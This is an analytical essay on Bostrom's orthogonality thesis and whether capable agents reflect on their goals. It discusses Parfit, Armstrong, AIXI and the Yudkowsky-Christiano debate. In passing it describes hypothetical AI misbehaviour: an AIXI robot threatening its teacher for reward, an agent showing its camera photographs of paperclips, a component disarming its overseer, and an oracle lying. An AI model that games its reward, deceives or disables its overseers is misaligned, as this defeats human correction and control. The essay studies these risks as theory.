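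Danaher asks whether high intelligence might be incompatible with some goals, as low intelligence is with others. Bostrom's caveats give little reason to think so. Limits on memory and processing power rule out fewer goals as an agent becomes more capable. The desire to be stupid does conflict with high intelligence, but only because it is a desire about intelligence, so the conflict doesn't extend to goals like counting sand. Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence*, a longer defence of a slightly narrower thesis, sets aside goals about the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for it to hold. If high intelligence rules out bad goals, it must do so in some other way, and the usual suggestion is that intelligent agents would learn moral truths and act on them.

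### If beliefs can motivate

Hume held that no belief moves anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, an agent could learn every moral truth and remain unmoved. Danaher sets out the objection that Hume's theory would block:

1. The more intelligent an agent is, the more accurate its beliefs are, including its moral beliefs.
2. An agent with accurate moral beliefs is motivated to act on them.
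3. Accurate moral beliefs forbid some final goals.
4. So the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is that some final goals are closed to it.

A Humean rejects the second step. But many philosophers think that a belief such as "this would be cruel" can motivate a person by itself, so Bostrom does not rest the thesis on Hume. He gives three ways the thesis could be true even if beliefs can motivate.

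An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motive that its beliefs supply. A machine might be slightly reluctant to melt down a hospital for wire and still want the wire far more. Danaher doubts this because he thinks a moral belief would give an agent a decisive reason to act. But a decisive reason need not be the strongest motive. Someone may drive home drunk while believing that he must not. To rule out agents like him, the objector has to claim that moral beliefs outweigh every possible desire, which is a much stronger claim than that they motivate.

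Bostrom also suggests that an agent could become arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring the motivating beliefs. In 2012 Danaher found this puzzling, since finding means to ends seems to require accurate beliefs about the world. He was more sympathetic in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), where he compared it to Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection favours beliefs that help organisms survive, whether or not they are true. Bostrom needs only the weaker claim that a planner can be wrong about things that don't affect its plans. Later in his paper he describes the standard measure of what information is worth to an agent, which is the expected value of its best decision with the information minus the expected value without it. Information that would never change a decision is therefore worth nothing. The paperclip counter would value learning the price of wire but not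 learning whether paperclips are worth making, since each plan yields the same number of them either way. It might still find out by accident, perhaps while studying its customers, but its intelligence gives it no incentive to look.

Last, Bostrom suggests that someone might build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs or desires. He says the thesis would hold if builders could give such a system any final goal. Danaher rightly objects that this merely restates the thesis. An objection about beliefs can't apply to a system without beliefs, but it doesn't follow that every goal is possible for it.

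### Why Bostrom wrote "intelligence" and not "rationality"

Some philosophers use "rationality" to mean more than skill at finding means. Bostrom's example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined a man who cares equally about the quality of his experiences in all parts of his future, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he cares in the normal way about what is happening to him. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, and he knows that the pain will be his and will hurt as much as it would on any other day. Yet he prefers great suffering on a future Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference was irrational.

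Bostrom takes no position on whether Parfit was right to call the man irrational. He asks readers to grant only that the man is not necessarily unintelligent. Someone could predict and plan superbly while lacking whatever sensitivity to reasons he would need to see that a Tuesday is no different from a Wednesday. Bostrom wrote about intelligence rather than rationality because he wanted to work out what different systems would do, and a system that a philosopher would call irrational may still be very powerful.

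Danaher calls this "a dubious definitional game". Bostrom can define his terms as he likes, as long as he draws no conclusions about rationality in the wider sense. But Danaher also suspects that anyone with great skill at planning couldn't keep up the indifference, and a definition can't settle whether he is right.

The philosopher Sharon Street examined this possibility in 2009 with a character called Hortense, who doesn't care in advance about pain she will feel on a Tuesday. Hortense books painful operations for Tuesdays to save a little on anaesthetic. Suppose an operation would cause her 100 units of pain on Tuesday without anaesthetic, or 1 unit on Wednesday with it. On Monday she gives Tuesday's pain no weight, so Tuesday scores 0 and Wednesday scores −1, and she books Tuesday. On Tuesday morning the scores are −100 and −1, and she wants to cancel. Street describes her as a person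 at war with herself. On Monday Hortense can foresee that she will want to cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the clinic, and her Tuesday self will know every detail of the plan.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, concludes that Hortense is instrumentally irrational by Bostrom's own standards. Bostrom holds that agents have an instrumental reason to preserve their final goals, and hers seem to change twice a week. This is a good objection to treating Parfit's man as a model of flawless planning, but it doesn't show that someone indifferent to Tuesdays can't plan well. Hortense's goals would also be stable if she stayed indifferent when Tuesday came, and on Monday she would prefer that because she wouldn't have to pay for the thugs.

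Street also described a steadier character who, because of some odd evolutionary history, becomes detached from pain every Tuesday, as a Buddhist monk might. He doesn't care about Tuesday's pain before or after it happens either. Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) objects that this man isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, since he doesn't suffer then. Even in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him.

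Chappell therefore proposes a purer case, in which the man's psychology is the same every day and his preferences refer to Tuesday as such. He must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday, during which a machine makes him believe it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on an actual Wednesday. The false belief prevents him from detaching from the pain. If he is truly indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, he chooses the intense suffering, which Chappell finds as irrational as ever.

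Chappell's version suits Bostrom's purpose better than the one Bostrom quoted. The man in Chappell's version ranks outcomes by the total pain on days other than Tuesday, and he keeps the same ranking all week. His utility function is the negative of that total, so he can satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and carry out plans that take years. Since his planning has no defect, anyone who still calls him irrational, as most people probably would, must be applying a standard to his ends.

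*The domain of orthogonality*, an essay that questions how far the thesis extends, replies that such indifference can damage planning. A man who wanted to minimize the suffering in his whole life would plan badly if he ignored Tuesdays. That is true, but Chappell's man has no such aim. An oddity makes an agent less intelligent if it interferes with the agent's goal, but not if it is part of that goal.

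### Objective moral facts

Bostrom extends his answer to morality. He argues that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if there are objective moral facts that any fully rational agent would understand, and that nobody could fully understand without being motivated to act on them. An agent might have perfect instrumental rationality but lack some other faculty that full rationality includes, or one that it would need to understand the moral facts completely.

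*The domain of orthogonality* accepts this as worded and asks how many goals such an agent could pursue well. If human behaviour depends partly on moral facts, an agent that doesn't understand them will predict people less accurately. It could still count sand, but it might be poor at any task that people would try to stop, such as turning them into paperclips. The essay describes a hopeful possibility in which the machine would need to predict people to overcome their resistance, and would have to learn the moral truths that guide them to do so. It would then be compelled to act on those truths.

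The essay acknowledges that the machine wouldn't need to predict anybody if its project was too small or too remote for people to notice in time, or if it was so powerful that their reactions made no difference. The argument also has a more basic gap. To predict what people will do, a machine needs to know what they believe is right, but it can know this without knowing what is right. An anthropologist can predict that villagers will refuse a certain food without accepting the taboo or even deciding whether it is justified. The essay allows that implicit knowledge of moral truths might not motivate a machine, and knowledge of other people's moral opinions seems even less likely to.

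If understanding moral facts would change an agent's goals, then Bostrom's thesis requires that an agent could be brilliant at planning without that understanding. Bostrom says this is possible, but he does not explain what faculty the agent would lack or why a general reasoner would do well without it.

In a footnote, Bostrom limits the thesis further. It implies that almost any pairing of goal and intelligence is logically possible, but not that builders who knew how to make a superintelligent agent could easily give it a goal of their choice. Tarsney restates the thesis just as modestly, saying that great skill at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that a trained system will have any particular final goal. The thesis is not enough to calculate the chance of a dangerous machine, just as knowing that a person can own a tiger is not enough to estimate how many people do.

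The thesis is compatible with predicting what a superintelligent agent would want, and Bostrom lists three grounds for doing so. First, if its designers can reliably give it a goal, they know the goal. Second, if someone makes it by copying a human brain in detail, it may inherit that person's motives, though the copying or later enhancements could corrupt them. Third, some means are useful for almost any end, so we may be able to guess many of its intermediate goals even if we know nothing about its final one.

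### From the thesis to the no-reflection claim

Danaher complains that Bostrom never argues for the thesis directly and only defends it against objections. Bostrom does offer one brief positive reason, which is that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal. People who move from the orthogonality thesis to the no-reflection claim usually rely on this remark. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

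1. Intelligence is skill at finding means to ends.
2. An agent with this skill can use it to serve any goal, whether or not the goal is worth having.
3. So judging whether the goal is worth having is not a necessary step in planning.

The conclusion is true, but it does not follow from these premises alone. If a planner can serve worthless goals, then good planning doesn't require correctly judging the goal to be worthwhile, but it might still require judging the goal in some way. Suppose a company can't start a project until a committee has discussed whether it is worthwhile, but can go ahead whatever the committee concludes. The company could pursue any project, good or bad, but only after that discussion. An agent might likewise be unable to plan without judging its goals, but judge them badly or ignore the result.

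The paperclip counter chose between its plans by comparing their expected utilities, without assessing whether paperclips are worth making. This procedure directly supports the claim that an agent can act rationally without examining its own goals, and would do so even if the orthogonality thesis were false. However, it supports the claim only for agents whose goals are definite enough to be used to score outcomes. This excludes the woman who wanted a good holiday but had not yet decided what one would be.

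The procedure shows that an agent could plan well without examining its goals. That is enough if "rationally" refers to coherence between ends and means. If it refers to what an agent has reason to do, Bostrom's thesis doesn't settle the question, because he deliberately left that subject out. He allows that the man who ignores Tuesdays may fall short of full rationality. Anyone who cites Bostrom to show that a fully rational agent need not examine its goals is therefore crediting him with a claim he declined to make.

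Bostrom's thesis is about which goals an agent could have, not how often or how well the agent thinks about them, so it also doesn't imply that capable agents will not reflect on their goals. In the same way, people at any level of wealth could have any religion, but the rich might still think about religion more than the poor do. Müller and Cannon, whose main objection is that arguments about AI risk use "intelligence" in two senses, interpret the thesis as denying any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. Bostrom's wording doesn't support this interpretation.

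Bostrom allows several exceptions to goal preservation. One is an agent that would have to think about its values because its final goal is to become an agent motivated by certain values, such as compassion. In his conclusion, he says we can't simply assume that a superintelligence will share the values people associate with wisdom, such as benevolence, humility and a taste for contemplation. He adds that builders might deliberately create one that does.

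Writers who accept that machines could have strange goals still disagree about how much those machines would reflect. Häggström thinks a superintelligent agent could examine its final goals and sometimes would. He notes that people find it useful to step back and look at their lives from outside, and seem to do this more than other animals. He admits that projecting this trend onto machines is wild extrapolation, and suspects that the answer may depend on their design. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) is far more confident, predicting that superintelligent systems will carry out moral reflection "at a level no human can match", because people reflect only now and then and often cannot see what shapes their moral judgements. These are reasons to think that a machine could reflect better than we do if it tried. A chess engine could probably examine its opponent's openings more thoroughly than its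 creators ever have, but whether it does so depends on what it is trying to do.

Bostrom's thesis also does not imply that reflection would be useless to an agent that can plan without it. *Architectural Wisdom* draws almost the opposite lesson from the thesis. It argues that because an optimizer can work perfectly without asking whether its goal deserves to be optimized, AI systems need a separate function to ask. The paper calls this function wisdom and summarizes the division of labour as "Wisdom governs optimization; intelligence performs it." It concedes that the boundary between the two is not sharp and that there is not yet a good way to measure wisdom. Still, its proposal fits the orthogonality thesis well, since the possibility that a system will pursue a bad goal without malfunctioning is a reason to add a separate check on its goals.

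Whether reflecting on its goals would be useful to an agent depends on what those goals are. An agent that cared only about paperclips would lose time by wondering whether they mattered, and might make fewer of them if it changed its mind. An agent with vague or conflicting goals might be unable to act well without thinking about which of them matter most.

### Four ways the claims can combine

Two claims are logically independent if each could be true or false whether or not the other is true. To show that the orthogonality thesis and the no-reflection claim are independent, we need a coherent case for each of the four combinations of true and false, though the cases needn't all be likely.

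Both claims are true if Hubin is right that final ends are brute facts about an agent and that there are no rational grounds for or against them. The paperclip counter could then exist at almost any level of intelligence, and it would choose rationally by picking the plan with the most paperclips, even though it had never asked what was good about them.

The orthogonality thesis could be true even if the no-reflection claim is false. Petersen borrows an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, a perfectly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximize the suffering in the world. Suppose that such a man could exist and be as clever as anyone, and that the same is true of agents with nearly every other goal. Suppose also that a strict Kantian is right, and nobody chooses rationally without first asking whether reason permits his ends. Caligula never asks, so his choices are not rational, however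 well he plans his cruelties. This view is more demanding than it may seem, because a nurse who comforts her patients out of habit, and has never wondered whether their comfort is worth pursuing, would fail the same test. Many people who are happy to call Caligula irrational would hesitate to say it about her.

The reverse case would hold if intelligence brought certain values with it but nobody had to reflect on them. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* suggests that a mind may be unable to model social behaviour well without developing some real sense of social responsibility. Every highly intelligent agent would then care about others to some degree, and a superintelligence that cared only about paperclips would be impossible. These agents could act on their concern for others without ever asking whether it was justified, as most parents do with their concern for their children. Their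 choices would be rational if rationality required only that their means fit their ends.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that our world is somewhat like this. It calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. If this is right, values are part of intelligence long before anyone reflects on them. But Bostrom had already accepted that an evolved alien would probably have familiar motives. Unless evolution, or something like it, is the only route to intelligence, evidence about organisms can't rule out a mind with another origin.

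Both claims are false if planning requires an agent to reason about its final goals, and this reasoning always leads capable agents to good ones. Petersen offers such an argument, starting from the difficulty of stating even a simple goal completely. A machine told to maximize paperclips has to know whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, and objects that nobody will be left to clip paper with. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine must learn what its final goal is. Petersen thinks it would do this by looking for the most coherent fit among possible versions of the goal and its beliefs about the world, and that this amounts to reasoning about final goals.

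Petersen then argues that coherence would lead to ethics. A coherent planner cooperates with its future selves, and for software that can copy and rewrite itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant that carries on its goal. Petersen extends the connection back to the people who built the machine and gave it the goal. The machine could work out why they wanted paperclips, and would see that they did not want any if making them meant their own deaths. Because their goals also came from other people, the machine would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen considers close to ethical reasoning. He gives about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical in this way. He concedes that his argument fails if someone can specify a goal exactly, for instance by fixing the alloy, shape and size of a paperclip in advance.

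The weakest step in the argument is the one from caring about successors' goals to caring about predecessors' goals. An agent that wants paperclips has an obvious reason to make sure its successors want them too, since they will then make more. It has no similar reason to adopt its predecessors' wishes. Learning why its designers wanted paperclips would help it only if its goal was already to do what they meant. Without that goal, it could understand their intentions perfectly and treat them only as facts about its history, just as a man can understand why his grandfather wanted him to be a priest and still choose another career.

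## Arguments for stronger and weaker versions, 2013 to 2024

Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out to provide the direct argument that Danaher had found missing from Bostrom's paper. In *General purpose intelligence* (2013), he began by conceding that the orthogonality thesis, "taken literally, is false".

### Armstrong's restricted thesis

Armstrong's counterexamples are goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. One resembles Bostrom's case of a mind that wants to be stupid, and Armstrong adds that it is hard to see how such an agent could have become clever. Another relies on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent system of proof rich enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. The agent in this case wants to prove the statement that a cleverer version of itself could not prove. It can never become intelligent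 enough to reach its goal, because each gain in intelligence changes the statement it has to prove.

Armstrong also excludes goals that are too unwieldy to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe or one that the agent needs twenty years to check. He does allow impossible goals. A machine could aim to disprove a basic rule of logic, and it would still have that goal after it soon realized that this meant showing that logic contradicts itself.

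With these exceptions, his restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He leaves out lower levels of intelligence because anyone who has a clever agent can make it stupider. For machines that people could build, he defends a still weaker claim, that high intelligence constrains a machine's possible final goals very little. He thinks his arguments make this more likely but don't prove it. He first considers theoretical agents with unlimited computing power, then machines about as capable as people, and finally superintelligence.

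### AIXI and the Legg-Hutter measure

Armstrong's main example of a theoretical agent is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings. In each cycle k it takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a number r, which is its reward. It lives for m cycles. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule by which it chooses its next action:

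aₖ := arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum runs over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. Here U is a universal computer, which can run any program, not a utility function.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each program q is a guess about the world that takes the agent's actions and outputs the observations and rewards that would follow. AIXI drops any program whose output conflicts with what has already happened. A program ℓ bits long has a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so every extra bit halves the weight and the simplest guesses count most. The square bracket adds up the rewards still to come. The sums average over what might happen, and the maxima that alternate with them represent AIXI choosing the best action at each later cycle.

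Suppose two cycles remain, AIXI can press a left or a right button, and only two programs fit its history. Program A is 3 bits long, so its weight is 1/8, and under it the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. Program B is 5 bits long, so its weight is 1/32, and under it the right button gives 3 and the left gives 0. Either first press will reveal which program is correct, so AIXI can press the better button the second time. Pressing left first gives 1 + 1 = 2 under A and 0 + 3 = 3 under B, for a weighted total of 2/8 + 3/32 = 11/32. Pressing right first gives 0 + 1 = 1 under A and 3 + 3 = 6 under B, for a weighted total of 1/8 + 6/32 = 10/32. AIXI therefore presses left. If the rewards for the two buttons were swapped in both programs, the same rule and weights would lead it to press right.

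Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, used similar ingredients to measure intelligence, which they define informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one complicated environment among infinitely many. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher. AIXI has the highest possible score.

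The goal enters both formulas through the reward. Hutter explains in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that a designer usually doesn't know the agent's utility function or its environment in advance. Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into each agent, but this would have limited the agent to that goal. They also considered telling the agent its goal in words, but this would have excluded agents without language. They settled on a reward signal, like the treats people use to train a dog. The environment determines what earns a reward, so a new task requires changing μ but not the agent. Armstrong relies on this when he argues that any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal and given to AIXI.

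AIXI is a clear formal model of how an agent could act rationally without examining its goals, because its rule has no step for evaluating whether reward is worth having. It is less convincing as proof of the orthogonality thesis, because its final goal is always the same. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the agent's goal is in a sense fixed, since it wins at chess or makes paperclips as a way to get reward. Hutter suggests that a robot with an AIXI brain might manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. A machine whose final goal was to make paperclips would gain nothing by frightening its teacher into reporting more of them. Yudkowsky agrees that AIXI-tl, a computable variant, can care only about what it senses and would be hard to rework to care about making massive diamonds. He doesn't regard this as a counterexample, because the thesis requires only that some design exists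 for each goal.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) removes part of the difficulty. It replaces AIXI's reward with any continuous utility function over the agent's whole history of actions and observations, and proves that a best policy exists for each such function. A utility function is continuous, roughly, if a long enough beginning of a history determines the history's value as closely as one likes. The goal can now be chosen freely. But a history contains only what the agent did and observed, so a goal about paperclips is still a goal about evidence of paperclips. If the agent ranks histories by how many paperclips its camera shows, it could do just as well by holding photographs of paperclips up to the lens.

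Armstrong also describes AIXI as more successful than any other agent, up to a finite constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that this depends on the choice of universal computer, which determines which programs are short. With an unlucky choice, AIXI starts out almost certain that departing from a particular course of action will send it to "hell", where it never gets reward again. It follows that course as long as the rewards are tolerable, so it never discovers its mistake. The course can be any that a computer could follow, including a very lazy one. This AIXI's intelligence score can be close to the minimum when measured with a different universal computer. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can relieve the problem. These results undermine the claim that AIXI is the best possible agent,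 but they don't tie intelligence to any particular goal, because a bad starting belief can hamper AIXI whatever the reward is for.

AIXI also cannot exist, because no computer can carry out its calculation. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that AIXI therefore can't represent itself as part of the world, since it considers only computable environments. We therefore learn little from AIXI about what an agent would do if it could inspect and rewrite its own goals.

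To get from AIXI to agents that could exist, Armstrong imagines a designer with AIXI's powers and some goal G. It would design the machine best at achieving G in our universe, and this machine would be the capable agent he is looking for. But the best machine with goal G might still be poor at achieving it, just as the best boat made of sugar would be a poor boat.

Armstrong then lists what someone who denies the thesis has to accept. For some goal G, a human society with huge resources and a million years to work could not design an efficient machine that pursued G, and neither evolution nor training could produce one. Armstrong finds this extraordinary, but the same society could not build a perpetual-motion machine either, which surprises nobody because it would violate the laws of physics. His list sounds incredible only to someone who already doubts that anything rules out machines with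 goal G. One item on the list is a stronger argument. If no efficient system could pursue G, then even a wealthy society that badly wanted G could not pursue it efficiently, since a society is also a system for achieving goals, yet armies, churches and companies have pursued very different goals with great skill.

### From human-level machines to superintelligence

The second step is trivial for machines with an explicit utility function, since builders can replace the function without changing the planning. Armstrong therefore concentrates on machines without one, such as neural networks and digital copies of human brains. He starts from the range of human motives, which includes those of saints, serial killers, conceptual artists and crowds who enjoyed public executions. He thinks people could build a human-level machine with a goal similar to any that a human being has had. They could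 then go further by rewarding a saintly machine for ever more saintly behaviour, or by building a machine whose only goal was to frustrate someone else's plans.

Armstrong's most inventive suggestion relies on threats, since people will do almost anything to avoid being killed, and being threatened doesn't make them less intelligent. A builder could put the source of the threat and its target into one machine. A simple part would measure progress towards making paperclips, and a clever part that valued its own survival would know that the simple part could erase it. Armstrong treats the combination as a single agent that wants paperclips, because he counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. But the clever part still wants to survive, and if it found a way to disarm the simple part, it would no longer have a reason to make paperclips.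 The example shows that builders could get clever machines to do a wide variety of things, which isn't quite the same as giving them a wide variety of final goals.

Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable for superintelligence, because the process that creates one might only be able to produce superintelligences with certain goals. He distinguishes two versions of this objection. "Incompleteness" is the claim that no superintelligence we design could have goals in certain large categories. "Convergence" is the much stronger claim that every superintelligence we design would end up with one of a small set of goals.

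Armstrong argues against convergence by considering designers who want a machine to have goal G and know that its goals might change. If superintelligent machines tended to become moral, immoral designers would do everything they could to prevent this, since a moral machine would no longer serve them. Convergence would occur only if all these efforts failed, for almost every G. He also notes that the difficulty of giving a machine the intended goal is no evidence for convergence. Failed attempts could produce many different goals, just as an archer who keeps missing the target usually scatters arrows over a wide area instead of hitting the same tree every time.

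Determined people can fail, however, to prevent something they don't understand, as surgeons failed to prevent infections when they knew nothing about germs. Armstrong's argument shows that convergence would have to be very robust, but anyone who thinks that every sufficiently clever mind sees the moral truth and acts on it already believes convergence is that robust. Armstrong deliberately leaves moral realism out of his paper, so he has no separate answer to that person. He also admits that his argument has less force against incompleteness.

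Armstrong's other main argument uses an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what would happen if someone made a certain decision. Suppose engineers connect an oracle to a human-level machine with goal G. The machine asks the oracle what each action would lead to and chooses the one that best achieves G. Together they form a superintelligent system with goal G, whatever G is, so anyone who denies the thesis must hold that nobody could build an oracle. Armstrong finds this hard to believe because every superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its own actions, and it would be strange if that skill could serve only certain goals.

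The combination would work perfectly in chess. A player usually has only a few dozen legal moves, so a beginner could ask the oracle about each one and always play the best. But nobody can list all the ways of making paperclips. A human-level machine would ask only about plans it had thought of, so to match a superintelligence it would need an oracle that suggested plans as well as assessing them. The oracle would also have to cooperate, and if great intelligence brought moral motives with it, the oracle might refuse to answer, or lie, once it worked out what its answers were for.

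Believers in convergence can therefore accept that nobody could build an oracle that would serve every purpose. But this makes their position harder to defend, because they must then claim that intelligence produces moral motives even in systems built only to answer questions, and that engineers cannot stop it from doing so. Armstrong makes the position harder still by arguing that people could promise a moral superintelligence a large enough reward to serve G for one day, switch it off before paying, and start a fresh copy the next morning.

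### Being paid to make paperclips

Even if all of Armstrong's devices worked, agents with strange goals might be less efficient than others, for example if they had to be deceived again every day. Yudkowsky therefore separates two forms of the thesis. The weak form is that, since making paperclips is a tractable goal, some possible agent optimizes for it. The strong form is that such an agent is as tractable as its goal, so it need not be complicated or inefficient or have any "weird defects of reflectivity".

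Under the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, a goal can be hard in itself, but being an agent that wants it adds no further difficulty. For example, no amount of money would help people make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, because the difficulty is in the goal itself.

Yudkowsky asks us to imagine that aliens credibly offer us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make many paperclips. We wouldn't forget to eat, and we would do scientific research if it was likely to lead to better factories. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same questions about how many paperclips each policy would produce. If the strong form is true, such an agent could answer them at least as well as we would, or as a superintelligent version of us would, if we were working for pay.

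The test also shows what a defect of reflectivity would be. Suppose a paperclip maximizer could keep its goal only by never noticing that paperclips are pointless. Its builders would have to give it a blind spot, which might impair its thinking about other subjects, such as psychology or its own design. A superintelligence that made paperclips for pay could admit they were pointless and carry on, so it would be the better planner. The strong form would then be false, although the weak form could still be true. In that case an agent might be able to act without examining its goals, as the no-reflection claim requires, but only by being less intelligent than it could have been.

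The payment test shows that planning to make paperclips is no harder than planning any other task of the same size, but not that an agent that wants paperclips is equally easy to build. A woman paid by the aliens to make paperclips keeps her ordinary motives and will stop when the payments stop. Yudkowsky accepts that the thesis would be in doubt if agents had special difficulty working out how to keep pursuing paperclips, or designing successors that would. Whether they would have such difficulty depends on how self-modifying agents treat their goals.

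### Could a capable mind believe that 2 + 2 = 5?

One of Yudkowsky's arguments relies on the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible descriptions, so the claim that some mind has a given property has that many chances to be true. He raises the objection that this argument proves too much, since it also implies that some extremely capable mind believes that 2 + 2 = 5. We would expect such a mind to be weak, or to need elaborate protection from its own mistake, and the same may be true of a mind devoted to paperclips.

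Yudkowsky concedes that, on the argument from numbers alone, someone who doubts the thesis could reasonably regard the two cases as alike. As a comparison, a commenter on his page noted that there are infinitely many integers, but none has two different prime factorizations. Yudkowsky replied that the argument from numbers was meant to stop people from asking what "AI" will want, as though it were a single foreign tribe, and that other arguments are needed to complete the case.

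Those other arguments don't carry over to arithmetic. A builder who believes that 2 + 2 = 5 will buy two packs of two bolts for a bracket that needs five. The mistake spoils plans of every kind, whereas someone who wants paperclips can count bolts as well as anybody. Evidence also affects beliefs and goals differently. An agent that thinks the sky is probably green has good reason to look up, because it will act more effectively if it finds out it is wrong. A paperclip maximizer has no comparable reason to let a sensor reading change what it wants, since it would expect the change to lead to fewer paperclips. And researchers have written down agent designs that accept any utility function, but nobody has a design that works equally well whatever answer one enters for 2 + 2.

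This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that wanting paperclips is too strange for a clever mind. It is less effective against someone who thinks that paperclips are worthless and that this is a truth like those of arithmetic. On that view, the maximizer may well be making a mistake, but it can still get every bolt, price and delivery date right.

### Christiano on efficiency

Yudkowsky said he was 99 per cent confident in the thesis. Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments on Yudkowsky's page that this level of confidence seemed "clearly crazy" if the thesis covers efficiency as well as possibility.

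Yudkowsky and Christiano then tried to settle how efficient an agent would have to be for the thesis to count as true. Yudkowsky asked whether it would be enough for a paperclip maximizer to be 95 per cent as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and roughly 100 per cent as technologically sophisticated. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, on which the gap in efficiency approaches zero as systems become more sophisticated. If 50 per cent efficiency was enough, he would call the thesis very likely, but would still put its probability below 99 per cent.

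He described several ways in which the stricter version could fail. A powerful agent might contain many internal processes, some of them good mainly at spreading themselves. An agent with a definite goal would have to keep suppressing these processes, while one that only wanted to expand its influence could save that effort by letting them compete. Alternatively, the most useful learning methods might work by optimizing what a system senses, so redirecting them towards the outside world would use up a constant share of its resources.

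Christiano's third possibility is that a system's goal may have to shape its small decisions as well as its large ones. A system that devotes just 0.0000001 per cent of its storage and internal communication to its goal can use the goal to guide only fairly large-scale decisions. Similarly, a company can keep its purpose in a short document at head office only if its accountants and drivers can do their jobs without consulting it. If smaller decisions also have to reflect the goal, complex goals would take more resources to pursue than simple ones. Partly for this reason, Christiano thought that human values were much more likely than the goal of making paperclips to be the exception to the thesis, and that most plausible failures of orthogonality would be bad news.

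Christiano thought a small handicap would be regrettable but far from catastrophic. In a simple model, two projects race and the more productive one takes over the world. Luck affects each project's productivity, with a standard deviation of a factor of two. A project with a 5 per cent handicap still wins about 48 per cent of the time, though Christiano noted that the handicap would matter more in a longer race, as luck averaged out. On the same assumptions, a project half as productive as its rival would win about 24 per cent of the time. Whether a project is 95 or 50 per cent as productive as its rival therefore matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to build a machine with good goals while others build less scrupulous ones.

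Christiano's doubts are mainly about the strong form. The weak form requires only that an agent can exist, even if it is half as efficient as its rivals. AIXI doesn't support the strong form, because an agent with unlimited computing power has no need to be efficient. Christiano thought the only robust argument for the thesis was that agents with unlimited computing power could probably have any goal, and he wasn't completely sure even of that.

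*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) takes the worry about competition further. It grants that strange minds are possible, but argues that when agents compete and improve themselves, selection systematically favors those whose goals involve gaining intelligence and keeping options open. This may well be true, but the strong form as Yudkowsky states it concerns how hard it is to design an agent with a given goal, so the argument doesn't count against it. A paperclip maximizer could be as simple and efficient as its goal allows and still lose to rivals whose only goal was to spread.

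### From possible to likely

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* (2022) objects that people argue for one claim and then rely on another. They show that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, but then argue as if they had shown that such a machine has a substantial chance of being dangerous, or even that intelligence and goals are unrelated, so that a machine with goals compatible with human survival would be a fluke.

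The essay attributes the confusion partly to terminology. Many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Armstrong's claim that intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on goals could mean that few combinations of the two are impossible, but it could also suggest that we can infer almost nothing about a machine's goals from its intelligence. In a small poll on what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. These polls are too small to show how common the confusion is, but they suggest that wording contributes a lot to it.

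To estimate how likely a machine is to have bad goals, we need to know how people will produce it. Developers train machines for particular purposes, test them, and try to correct the ones that behave badly. A goal picked at random from all the goals anyone could describe would almost certainly have no place for human beings, but developers don't pick goals that way. Whether their methods give machines good goals depends on how training works, which we can't learn just from knowing what minds are possible.

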